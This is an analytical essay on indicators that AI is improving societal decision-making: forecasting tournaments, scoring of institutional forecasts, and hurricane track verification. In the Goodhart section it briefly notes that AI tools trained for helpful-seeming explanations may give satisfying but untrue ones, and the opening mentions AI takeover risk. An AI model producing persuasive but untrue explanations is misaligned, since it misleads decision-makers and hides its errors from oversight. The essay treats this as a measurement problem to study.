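# Observable Indicators That AI Is Raising Civilizational Competence

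## What civilizational competence means and what would count as evidence of it

Civilizational competence is how well a society, through its institutions, foresees problems, chooses responses, carries them out and cooperates with other societies. The term comes from sociology, and people concerned about advanced AI now use it to ask whether humanity will cope with the technology. Nobody can measure this competence directly, so showing that it has risen requires an indicator, which is something measurable that people take as evidence of it. Possible indicators include the accuracy of official forecasts and the number of days between the first case of a new disease and the first public warning.

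The question matters for AI because some people in AI alignment hope that AI will help with problems that alignment would not solve. Alignment research tries, roughly, to make AI systems do what their users intend. Success would still leave humanity with misuse, arms races and the decision of when to build more powerful systems. They reason that governments and companies with good AI advisers should make better decisions about these problems. If they are right, some indicator should move as AI spreads, but it is much less clear which one, or how far it would have to move to count as evidence.

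### The argument from unforced errors

In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024), Lukas Finnveden argues that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors". Very few powerful people want AI to seize control, but he thinks many of them underestimate the chance that it will. His own probability of a takeover would more than halve if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the danger. He reasons similarly about human extinction, since powerful people don't want it and he strongly suspects that they could stop the few people who do.

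This is one person's estimate, and it depends heavily on the condition that people already have accurate beliefs. It leaves open how likely AI advice is to produce such beliefs. Finnveden gives a reason to doubt that it will, which is that political and self-serving forces distort what people believe today, on top of any shortage of evidence or skilled labour. He does not expect those forces to go away by themselves, so he separates the work of making AI better at finding the truth from the work of getting people to trust its findings to the right degree.

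In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues more broadly that AI could forecast risks, advise decision-makers, negotiate, and help states check that others are keeping an agreement. It could also improve institutions in general, though he considers that route too diffuse to be a main target for safety work. He sees the work as urgent because AI will speed up the development of more capable AI in any case, so protective work that still moves at human speed would fall behind. His practical worries include a lack of time and political will. In an earlier essay, *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), he notes that if humanity could already pause AI development and mainly lacks the will, it is unclear how much AI labour would add.

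### From post-communist Europe to AI

In *Civilizational Incompetence* (1993), the Polish sociologist Piotr Sztompka tried to explain why the countries of Eastern and Central Europe were recovering so slowly after communism. He blamed a cultural legacy that included weak entrepreneurial and civic habits. In *Pohled zpět* ("Looking Back", 1996), he explained civilizational competence by analogy with competence in a language. Just as a fluent speaker follows grammar without thinking about it, people in a modern society need a half-automatic command of the rules and habits that its institutions depend on. For example, a government can copy a foreign banking system in a few years, but there will be no credit if nobody repays debts.

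Luke Muehlhauser applied the term "civilizational competence" to AI in *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence* (2014), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He described a meeting where prominent people traded big ideas for improving the world. One proposed that countries copy each other's best practices, such as enrolling everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out. The others thought the idea was obviously good but impossible, and moved on. He argued that a civilization that cannot copy best practices is badly placed to control self-improving AI. As evidence on the other side, he acknowledged that an observer in 1950 might well have predicted an all-out nuclear war within fifty years, and the world avoided one, if only barely.

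Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) made the complaint more precise. Yudkowsky calls a part of society "adequate" in some respect if people have already taken the obvious cheap opportunities there, such as every clear chance to save ten thousand lives for a hundred thousand dollars. Where such chances remain, he looks for one of three causes: the decision-makers gain nothing from deciding well, they have no reliable way to learn what others know, or everyone is stuck in an arrangement that no single party can leave without loss.

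MIRI also separated the difficulty of the challenge from the competence of the civilization that meets it, and later writers kept this distinction. Carlsmith expresses the overall chance of avoiding failure as a sum over every form the alignment problem might take. Each term is the probability that humanity faces that form multiplied by the probability that it avoids failure if it does. Competence affects only the second probability. This complicates the search for indicators, because a good outcome can come from high competence or from an easy problem, and we can't tell which from the outcome alone.

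### A shortage of reasoning or a shortage of institutions

Zershaaneh Qureshi's 2025 article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, distinguishes two ways societies go wrong. Sometimes people misread the facts or fail to see what is coming. At other times they know about the problem but do too little or cannot agree on a joint response. Better reasoning addresses the first failure. The organ-donation story is an example of the second, since everyone at the meeting already had the answer.

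Zhengye Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, separated the two shortages experimentally, using groups of AI agents to stand in for organisations. One task had twelve possible answers and sixteen clue cards that each narrowed them down. No agent saw enough cards to solve the puzzle alone. Han's "institution" was a set of rules: each agent copied out its cards, a check compared every copy with the card the agent had seen, and the valid copies went into a shared table that a final model used to answer. With these rules, a language model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count is a rough gauge of a model's size) beat a 70-billion-parameter model without the rules by 58 percentage points.

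The gain depended on how completely the rules distributed the cards. With three agents, the small model was right 26% of the time when each agent held two cards and 96% of the time when each held four. When four agents covered all sixteen cards, it made no mistakes. In another task, several reports repeated the same wrong cue. The rules put the small model 68 points ahead because they required independent support for a claim, whereas voting counted repetitions.

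Han designed these puzzles so that information would get stuck, so we can learn little about ministries from the size of the effects. The rules helped only weakly when the task was to keep a changing record up to date, and for two of the three models tested the effect could have been zero. Rules also lose their advantage when a stronger model can sort the evidence itself. So a more capable adviser may fix an institutional failure in some cases, but in others it will reason very well from the wrong information. Qureshi hopes that AI can also help institutions directly, through tools that find acceptable deals or verify that the parties keep them.

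### Five steps from a capable AI to a better outcome

For AI advice to raise civilizational competence, five things have to happen:

1. The AI is capable of giving good advice.
2. The advice reaches the people who decide.
3. They use it.
4. Their decision is better than it would have been without it.
5. The outcome is better.

Most published evidence about AI concerns the first step. An AI that predicts world events as accurately as skilled human forecasters has passed that step, even if nobody in government reads its forecasts. The second and third steps are uptake, which means that deciders receive the advice and act on it. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) argues that model quality was until recently the main obstacle to useful truth-finding tools, and that adoption and trust will become a larger part of the difficulty as AI takes over the work of building them. Good advice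 can exist without uptake. Textbook economics had been available for decades when Muehlhauser asked a group of economists how to get policy-makers to adopt it, and they laughed and told him that they probably couldn't.

Using AI advice does not establish that people made better decisions either. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Participants chose a treatment from a grid, with the volume of fluid along one side and the dose of drugs that raise blood pressure along the other. The researchers recorded whether each choice was a plan the AI had mentioned, a plan at most one square away, or something else. They found no significant difference in how closely participants followed good and poor advice, so counting only how often people took the AI's suggestion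 would have given about the same score in both situations. A yes-or-no measure of use would also have missed that, when the advice was poor, participants who chose a neighbouring square had odds of picking the best treatment about 48 times as high as those who chose a square further away (95% interval 14 to 173).

Good advice can also make decisions worse even when everyone acts sensibly. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows this with a mathematical model of a decision-maker who hears the AI's advice, updates her beliefs, and then decides how much more information to pay for. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an official starts with even odds between two options. An inspection would identify the right one 95% of the time and costs a fifth of what a correct decision is worth to her. Without AI, she orders the inspection because it adds 45 percentage points to her chance of being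 right and costs the equivalent of 20. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, the inspection would add only 10 points, so she skips it, and her chance of being right falls from 95% to 85%.

She is better off overall, because what she saves by skipping the inspection outweighs the extra errors, but the people affected by her decisions may not be. In this example, any AI with an accuracy between 75% and 95% makes her final decision worse, while one at 74% does no harm because she still orders the inspection. *Does AI Help or Harm?* recommends that evaluators track what people go on to find out after they receive advice, as well as what they finally choose.

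The last step fails for two reasons. The first is luck. A health minister who buys vaccine for an outbreak that then dies out may have decided well. The second is that the outcome also depends on what other people decide. MIRI uses an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Left to themselves, hockey players almost never wear helmets, though almost all of them would vote for a helmet rule in a secret ballot. Playing without a helmet gives a slight edge, but when everybody does it, the edge disappears and the injuries remain. An excellent private adviser would still tell a player who cares most about winning to leave his helmet off.

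An arms race has the same structure, and the argument from unforced errors looks weakest here because two well-informed governments could each see the danger in an AI system and still build it, for fear that the other will. Better-informed leaders would help most where ignorance keeps them from a safer choice, or where advice comes with a way to make a joint commitment binding.

### A worked example: output, quality and reliance

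Productivity gains, decision quality and reliance are easy to confuse when an institution adopts AI. A productivity gain is more output for the same time or cost, whether or not the output is better. Decision quality is how sound a decision is, judged by its accuracy, reasoning or results, regardless of how long it took or how much it cost. Reliance is how much people or institutions depend on AI to do a task, whether or not it helps.

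Take an office that rules on building permits; all the numbers are invented.

| | Before AI | With AI | AI switched off two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a month | 100 | 140 | unknown |
| Sound decisions per 100 | 70 | 78 | 62 |

Assuming the same staff and budget, the productivity gain is 40%, and it would not change even if all 140 decisions were wrong.

The share of sound decisions rose from 70% to 78%. Together with the extra volume, this increased the number of sound decisions from 70 a month to about 109, while the number of unsound ones rose slightly, from 30 to about 31. That is probably a good result for building permits. For decisions where a single mistake can do irreversible damage, the number of mistakes may matter more than the percentage, and by that measure the office has not improved.

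Switching the AI off is a withdrawal test, which measures how well people perform without a tool they have become used to. Quality drops from 78% to 62%, so reliance on this measure is 16 points. Eight of those points are the improvement the AI had brought, and the other eight are a fall below the office's starting level of 70%. That fall suggests that the staff have lost skill, a possibility that experiments on skill loss examine. Had they kept their skill, quality would have returned to 70% and reliance would have been 8 points. Reliance is not a harm in itself (hospitals rely on electricity), but it indicates how far quality would fall in an outage. It may also give some indication of how well the staff could catch the AI's errors.

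### Four tests for an indicator

An indicator should measure the quality it stands for. The number of civil servants with an AI account measures access, and the number of permits issued measures output, but neither would change if the decisions got worse. Even the number of sound decisions per 100 depends on who judges soundness and how. If the reviewers use the same AI as the staff, the score may partly measure agreement between two copies of one system.

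It also needs a baseline to compare results against, adjusted for difficulty. Suppose half of the office's original cases were simple and half were hard, and the staff got 90% of the simple ones and 50% of the hard ones right. That gives the 70% in the table. If 70 in every 100 cases are later simple, the score rises to 78% with no change in anyone's ability, so easier work could account for the whole apparent improvement. If only 30 in 100 are simple, the score falls to the 62% that looked like lost skill. Comparing simple cases with simple ones and hard cases with hard ones corrects for this, but it requires someone to have recorded the difficulty before knowing the result.

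Even on identical cases, a rise after the arrival of AI need not be due to the AI. An evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it. If a similar office with no AI went from 70% to 76% over the same months, perhaps because the legislature had clarified the law, the AI's contribution is more like 2 points than 8. New software also tends to arrive with training and new procedures, and a plain comparison of offices counts their effects as the AI's. Han's experiments addressed this by keeping the whole workflow in place but breaking the one signal that was supposed to make it work, and Han credited the institution only if the gain then disappeared. For a whole civilization, there is no comparison case. The nuclear record that MIRI mentions, for example, is a single history, and nobody knows how likely disaster was.

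Finally, the indicator has to be hard to game once it becomes a target. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people start aiming at it. If the permit office's budget depended on its share of sound decisions, the manager could pass the hard cases to another department, and the score would climb while applicants waited longer. With AI, the same problem can arise without anyone cheating. Forethought points out that to improve a tool, developers need some signal of what "good" means. If they train it to give explanations that people find helpful, they may get explanations that are satisfying but untrue, and have no way to notice.

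How easily an institution can game an indicator depends largely on whether something outside the institution settles the answer. Forecasting does well here because the event either happens or doesn't, although forecasters can still make their record look better by choosing easy questions. But forecast accuracy belongs to the first of the five steps. Lives saved or wars avoided belong to the last, and are much closer to what people mean by competence, but a baseline and a counterfactual are hardest to find at that step.

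## AI forecasting tournaments and the accuracy of collective forecasts

In a forecasting tournament, people or AI systems give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score these forecasts against what happened. The practice owes much to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts in the 1980s. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that these experts did barely better than chance. Tetlock later described a small group of people who forecast well, whom he called "superforecasters". They have become the usual human standard for judging AI forecasts.

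In 2026 the best AI systems roughly caught up with superforecasters and other leading human forecasters on tournament questions. This is good evidence for the first of the five steps, but much weaker evidence that any society now foresees its problems better.

### Scoring a forecast

The commonest measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the probabilities and what happened:

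Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to an election win that happens and a 30% chance to a strike that doesn't. The squared errors are 0.04 and 0.09, so the score is 0.065. A forecaster who said 95% and 60% would have done better on the election but much worse on the strike, scoring about 0.18. Anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

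ForecastBench, one of the two main tournaments for AI, converts the Brier score into the Brier Index, on which higher scores are better. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so perfect forecasts score 100 and always forecasting 50% scores 50. The two forecasters in the example would score about 75 and 57. Harford reports that in October 2026 superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and general-purpose language models just above 61. All of these scores are closer to 50 than to 100, but nobody knows how close to 100 a forecaster could get, since some events may be unpredictable in principle.

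The other main tournament, FutureEval, reports a head-to-head score, which is the average amount per question by which the AI team did better than the human team on the same questions. Zero means that the teams were equally accurate, and a negative number means that the AI team did worse. Because both teams forecast the same questions, the comparison adjusts for difficulty. But the score is relative, so it would also rise if the human team got worse.

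### How the two tournaments work

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions, half of them "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where a crowd has already estimated the probability. A program generates the other half, the "dataset questions", from regularly updated data such as share prices and economic statistics. Entrants to the main leaderboard may use search tools, combine several models or train their own. They are ranked after 50 days, to allow enough questions to resolve.

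The forecasting platform Metaculus runs FutureEval, where developers enter AI forecasting programs, or bots, to answer questions from Metaculus' own question writers. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. Metaculus selects these forecasters, whom it calls Pros, for their record. It compared them with a team of ten bots, which it chose by their results on the other questions so that luck on the shared ones could not help a bot onto the team. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

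Both tournaments use events that have not happened yet, so models cannot have seen the answers. Several papers had already reported that AI matched superforecasters, mostly by testing models on past events. In a May 2026 review of the field, Metaculus said that it distrusted these results. A model may have seen the answer in its training data or found it through a search engine that misdates articles, and telling the model to pretend that it doesn't know does not solve this well. In one such paper, the AI narrowly beat the human crowd, but only after a statistical correction that was not applied to the crowd's forecasts, and the result did not hold up on other questions.

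### The gap closes

The series from FutureEval runs over six seasons:

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.935) |

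The bots did not gain on the Pros in the first year. Scores drifted in the Pros' favor, but the intervals were wide enough that this could be explained in several ways. The gap then almost disappeared. Luck is unlikely to explain the change, because the intervals for Q2 2025 and spring 2026 are far apart. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, Wilson (2026) could not tell whether the small further gain over the summer was real.

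A result this close to zero does not prove that the Pros and the bots are equally accurate, because the spring interval is compatible with a modest lead for the Pros or a smaller one for the bots. Individual rankings are noisier, but they still favour people. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. The bot team consists of the ten best bots from a large field. When Wilson combined all 274 summer bots into one team, it scored −12.08. An institution that bought a forecasting bot without checking its record could easily get one much worse than the headline result suggests.

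The narrowing gap could also understate the bots' progress, because the Pros use AI themselves. If AI has been making the Pros more accurate, the bots have improved by more than the gap has shrunk.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish the top AI systems from superforecasters. The leading AI system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and sets the final forecast. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The Institute had been watching for this because many market questions concern unusual, one-off events,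 for which past frequencies are less helpful.

The intervals for many of the systems overlapped substantially, and the Institute considered the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, for the first time. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, a skilled forecaster, explained that he had changed his mind since writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. He has an interest in the matter because he works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but he also warned that results like the Cup are closer to exhibition matches than to strict comparisons.

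### An old human baseline

The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their forecasts once, in July 2024. Two years later, AI systems are answering different questions, so the Institute compares the two groups by statistically adjusting for question difficulty. It admits that this adjustment "grows less reliable over time".

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply published about a week after the parity finding, makes this its main complaint. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, so it has a commercial reason to resist the finding, but its objections are still worth considering on their merits. It says that the 2024 group worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news comes in. It cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. If that is right, ForecastBench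 compares AI at its best with human forecasters working in conditions that reduce their accuracy.

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained of the opposite bias. ForecastBench compares a single AI system with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, and a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. Both complaints seem correct, but nobody has measured which bias is larger.

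The different questions look like a smaller problem, at least for the market half. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) checked whether the humans happened to get questions where the market was easier to beat. Correcting for this changed the humans' average advantage over the market only from 0.0173 to 0.0179 Brier points.

The same analysis found that tracking the index over time can show a loss of human skill that did not happen. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. ForecastBench scores each forecast relative to the difficulty of its question, then adds back the average difficulty of the whole pool before converting the result to the index. The old scores fell because the pool had become harder.

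FutureEval provides the best answer to the baseline objection because it recruits its Pros again each season. In July, Good Judgment itself praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmarks current and noted that the Pros had been winning "by a large margin". That was true of the results available then, but the spring analysis, published in September, showed that the margin had almost disappeared.

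The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new superforecaster round of ForecastBench for autumn 2026 and was still gathering the human forecasts in mid-October. It does not appear to have published results by early December. Good Judgment expects that the human baseline from another one-off round would also become outdated.

### Forecasters see the market price

On market questions, ForecastBench gives every forecaster the crowd's probability, taken from the source market ten days before forecasts are due. A system could do fairly well by repeating that probability. The Institute reported that forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

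Dominus calculated that in August 2026 a forecaster who submitted the displayed market price unchanged would have scored 70.93 on the Brier Index for market questions. ForecastBench also runs some plain models with and without the price. They scored 51.5 without it, barely better than coin-flipping, and 68.1 with it. Seeing the price raised their score by 16.6 points, but they would have scored higher still by copying it exactly.

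Dominus then tested whether each of 527 entries improved on the market. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market price and none was demonstrably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Each would pass a significance test without the correction, and Dominus thinks it fair to judge them that way because other people had singled out both before the analysis began.

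For the 442 figure, Dominus compared forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, which was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate than the displayed price. A system that copied the displayed price could therefore still count as worse than the market. Measured against the displayed price, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, still about three-quarters, scored no better than copying. The strongest systems do better by this comparison. Cassi's system scored 5.67 index points above the copying score, and the superforecasters scored 4.67 above it. The superforecasters had also seen the price, and some of them referred to it in their written reasoning.

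The objection therefore applies much more strongly to the typical entry than to the best ones. A market price is already a collective forecast that anyone can look up for free, so where a good one exists, an AI that comes close to it adds little. AI would add more on questions that no market covers, including most of what a ministry wants to know. The plain models had no access to news, so their 51.5 doesn't show how the best systems would do without a market price. FutureEval gives a better idea, because the standard prompt for Metaculus' own bots contains the question, some background and a summary of the news, but no market price. A bot that searches the web may still find one.

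The Financial Times compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI matched the market. In its account of the test, Good Judgment notes that the system's explanations referred to market trackers, and says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, markets swung towards expecting the Fed to stop raising rates, while the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. An adviser that mostly follows the market will be wrong when the market is, which may be when a government most needs good advice.

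### From a good forecast to a better decision

AI has changed the cost of forecasts even more than their accuracy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and that prediction markets cover only a small selection of popular questions. De Neufville estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files for one question, and followed Vatican newsletters for another. A small ministry that could never have hired a forecasting team can now get a forecast on almost anything. This is a large gain in forecasting productivity, but it does not show that anyone makes better decisions as a result.

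There is little evidence on people who forecast with AI help, and it is already dated. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, made people's forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate. Unlike a contest between bots, the experiment tested people using AI advice, but they were individuals who had nothing at stake and no department to persuade. AI was once clearly worse than good human forecasters, but the best bots now match professionals. Experiments should therefore also include the bot working alone, because a person who overrides it may make the forecast worse.

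Public evidence that governments act on AI forecasts of this kind is hard to find, though they may do so without announcing it. General figures on AI use in government would not show whether they do, since most office use has nothing to do with forecasting. Alexander assumes that it is hard to persuade politicians to take forecasts seriously, whoever makes them.

One problem is that tournament forecasts often don't tell decision-makers what they need to know. A finance minister who hears that there is a 30% chance of recession also needs to know how that chance would change if she cut taxes. Forecasters call this a conditional forecast, and several AI companies now sell them. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such questions and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought it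 was still behind top superforecasters and expected better measurements within months.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. If governments mostly cut taxes when a recession is already on the way, the chance of recession given a tax cut will be high, even if the cut itself helps. A minister deciding whether to cut taxes needs a causal forecast, which is a forecast of what her decision would change. Causal forecasts are very hard to score because she either cuts taxes or doesn't, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The Institute's researchers are trying to address this problem using a computer strategy game, Freeciv, in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. This is a sensible place to start, but much more work would have to succeed before skill at Freeciv could be treated as good evidence of skill at forecasting the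 effects of tax policy.

Good Judgment makes a related complaint about ForecastBench's questions. It cites the question of whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is officially a market question and so is supposed to require judgment about novel events. Good Judgment takes its own topics from decision-makers and says that AI has not matched the superforecasters in its client work, though it concedes that the sample is small. FutureEval's questions are closer to public affairs, but they resolve within months, while many policy decisions depend on what happens over years.

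Something may also be lost when a machine makes the forecast. Harford argues that much of the value of forecasting lies in the process, which makes experts and decision-makers think through possibilities together. He cites work by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. If officials query a bot instead, they could understand the problem less well and agree about it less even as their forecasts become more accurate, and a Brier score would measure only the change in accuracy.

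### Scoring an institution's own forecasts

A more direct indicator would be the accuracy of the forecasts that institutions make and use themselves, such as those in government budgets, intelligence reports and threat assessments. Weather services have scored their hurricane forecasts for decades, but few other parts of government keep comparable records. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes showed that intelligence forecasts can also be scored, by comparing Canadian analysts' forecasts with what later happened. Repeating this every year would show whether an institution's foresight was improving, which contests among bots cannot measure.

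The raw score would not be enough to show that AI had improved forecasting. Suppose an intelligence agency's Brier score improves from 0.18 to 0.15 in the year after it adopts AI. Over the same period, the score of a simple rule that gives each type of event its past frequency improves from 0.22 to 0.16. The agency's lead over the rule has then shrunk from 0.04 to 0.01, even though its raw score improved.

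| | Year before AI | Year with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's Brier score | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Simple rule's Brier score | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Agency's advantage | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The agency's forecasts were more accurate in the second year because that year was more predictable, but they beat a table of past frequencies by a smaller margin. A simple rule like this table is a better benchmark than an old AI model. Metaculus cites research in which models' forecasts became less accurate as their training data aged, so an agency whose skill had not changed would seem to improve when compared with an old model.

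The evaluator would still need a counterfactual, which the agency could provide by randomly assigning some questions to analysts with AI and others to analysts without it. The agency would also have to record its forecasts as numbers in advance, since an analyst who wrote that a coup "could happen" can claim to have been right either way. Somebody outside the agency should choose at least some of the questions, so that the agency can't pad its record with easy ones.

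Warnings that help prevent an event score badly for accuracy, and this problem has no neat solution. If an agency gives a 90% chance of an attack and the government acts in time to prevent it, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, even though both did their jobs. Scoring only events that the government cannot influence would avoid this, but it would leave out many of the most important warnings. It seems better to score warnings about preventable events separately and have reviewers judge whether the danger was real, although the main attraction of accuracy scores is that they don't rely on human judgment.

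### How well people foresaw AI progress

The argument from unforced errors depends on powerful people having accurate beliefs about AI, so forecasts of AI progress are a particularly relevant test. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October, including his own. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

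Some forecasts were far too low. Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected that by the end of the year AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, with an 80% success rate. AI passed that mark in April. Superforecasters predicted that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was $100 billion by July.

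The worst forecasting failure was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Alexander writes that even that summer, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that it would happen within the year. A 5% forecast for something that then happens scores about 0.90, close to the worst possible score. One such miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, because 5% events should happen one time in twenty, but a long run of misses in the same direction is stronger evidence.

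This run of misses is somewhat weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it looks. Todd was scoring in October, when a year-end forecast could already have proved too low but not yet too high. The misses are also correlated, since faster general progress moves mathematics, software and revenue together, so they count for less than the same number of unrelated errors. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

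Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described an unusually fast takeoff. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's authors, found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace described, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated AI revenue. It gave the largest AI company annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

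Todd's ranking of experts above superforecasters may be peculiar to AI. An earlier tournament, on catastrophic risks, collected forecasts from 169 people in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of the questions and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. A good general record apparently did not keep superforecasters from falling behind experts on a subject where the trend itself was speeding up. Todd attributes some of his own errors to this acceleration. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new.

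Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress, so an AI that only matches their accuracy is less reassuring on questions about AI than on other subjects. Alexander reports that AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress too, though some of the experts he consulted doubt that forecasting AI poses any special problem. Alexander expects people who work on AI safety to be much easier to persuade to use AI forecasts than politicians, and he hopes the forecasts could soon guide their grants and policy work. The first people willing to use AI forecasts may therefore work in a field where forecasters have recently done badly.

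## Hurricane, monsoon and flood warnings

The US National Hurricane Center publishes numerical forecasts that people in coastal areas act on, and it scores their accuracy after every season. In 2025 its forecasters began using AI models routinely. One of these models, from Google DeepMind, has since predicted storm paths more accurately than the forecasters have. If AI is making any public institution better at predicting hazards, the improvement should be measurable in the Center's scores.

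Official track forecasts improved in 2025, and AI probably contributed. It is harder to show that better forecasts help people in a storm's path make better decisions. The strongest evidence for this comes from a trial with Indian farmers, but the trial used a forecasting method older than today's AI weather models.

### How the Center scores a forecast

While a storm is active, the Center issues a forecast every six hours. Each forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and its strongest sustained wind at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season, staff reconstruct each storm's actual path and strength. The track error is the distance between the forecast and reconstructed positions, in nautical miles (one is 1.85 km). The intensity error is the difference between the forecast and reconstructed wind speeds, in knots (one is 1.15 mph).

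To adjust for the difficulty of each year's storms, the Center also runs a deliberately simple statistical forecast. For tracks this is CLIPER5, a model that extrapolates from a storm's present motion and the paths of past storms, with no information about the current state of the atmosphere. The Center reports its own result as skill, the percentage by which it beat this baseline:

Skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

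In the Atlantic in 2025, official two-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 53.4 nautical miles on average, compared with 190.6 for the baseline model, CLIPER5. The official forecasts therefore had a skill of 72%, meaning their average error was 72% smaller than the baseline's. A similar model, Decay-SHIFOR5, is the baseline for intensity forecasts.

Some critics consider these models poor measures of difficulty. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) defends them with an unpublished Center study of 1990 to 2009. In that study, CLIPER5's errors accounted for 67% of the year-to-year variation in official track errors one day ahead, but only 23% five days ahead. The adjustment therefore seems reasonable for short forecasts and fairly weak for long ones.

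### The official record for 2025

The official Atlantic forecasts compare with the previous five years as follows:

| Forecast | Error, 2025 | Error, 2020–24 | Skill, 2025 | Skill, 2020–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track, 1 day | 32.6 | 34.3 | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| Track, 2 days | 53.4 | 58.7 | 72.0% | 71.1% |
| Track, 3 days | 85.2 | 89.8 | 71.0% | 69.6% |
| Track, 4 days | 110.5 | 128.7 | 71.0% | 64.9% |
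| Track, 5 days | 162.0 | 185.4 | 63.1% | 56.5% |
| Intensity, 1 day | 9.2 | 7.3 | 30.8% | 31.1% |
| Intensity, 2 days | 13.7 | 10.0 | 40.7% | 39.4% |
| Intensity, 3 days | 15.8 | 10.9 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| Intensity, 5 days | 20.4 | 13.6 | 46.0% | 31.7% |

Track errors were below the five-year average at every lead time. One day ahead, though, the storms were easier to forecast than usual, and skill fell slightly despite the lower error. The gain was clearer at four and five days, where errors fell by 14% and 13% even though the storms were a little harder to forecast than usual. But the difficulty adjustment is least reliable at those lead times. The sample is also small, because the Center could score only 64 five-day forecasts, many of them successive forecasts of the same few storms.

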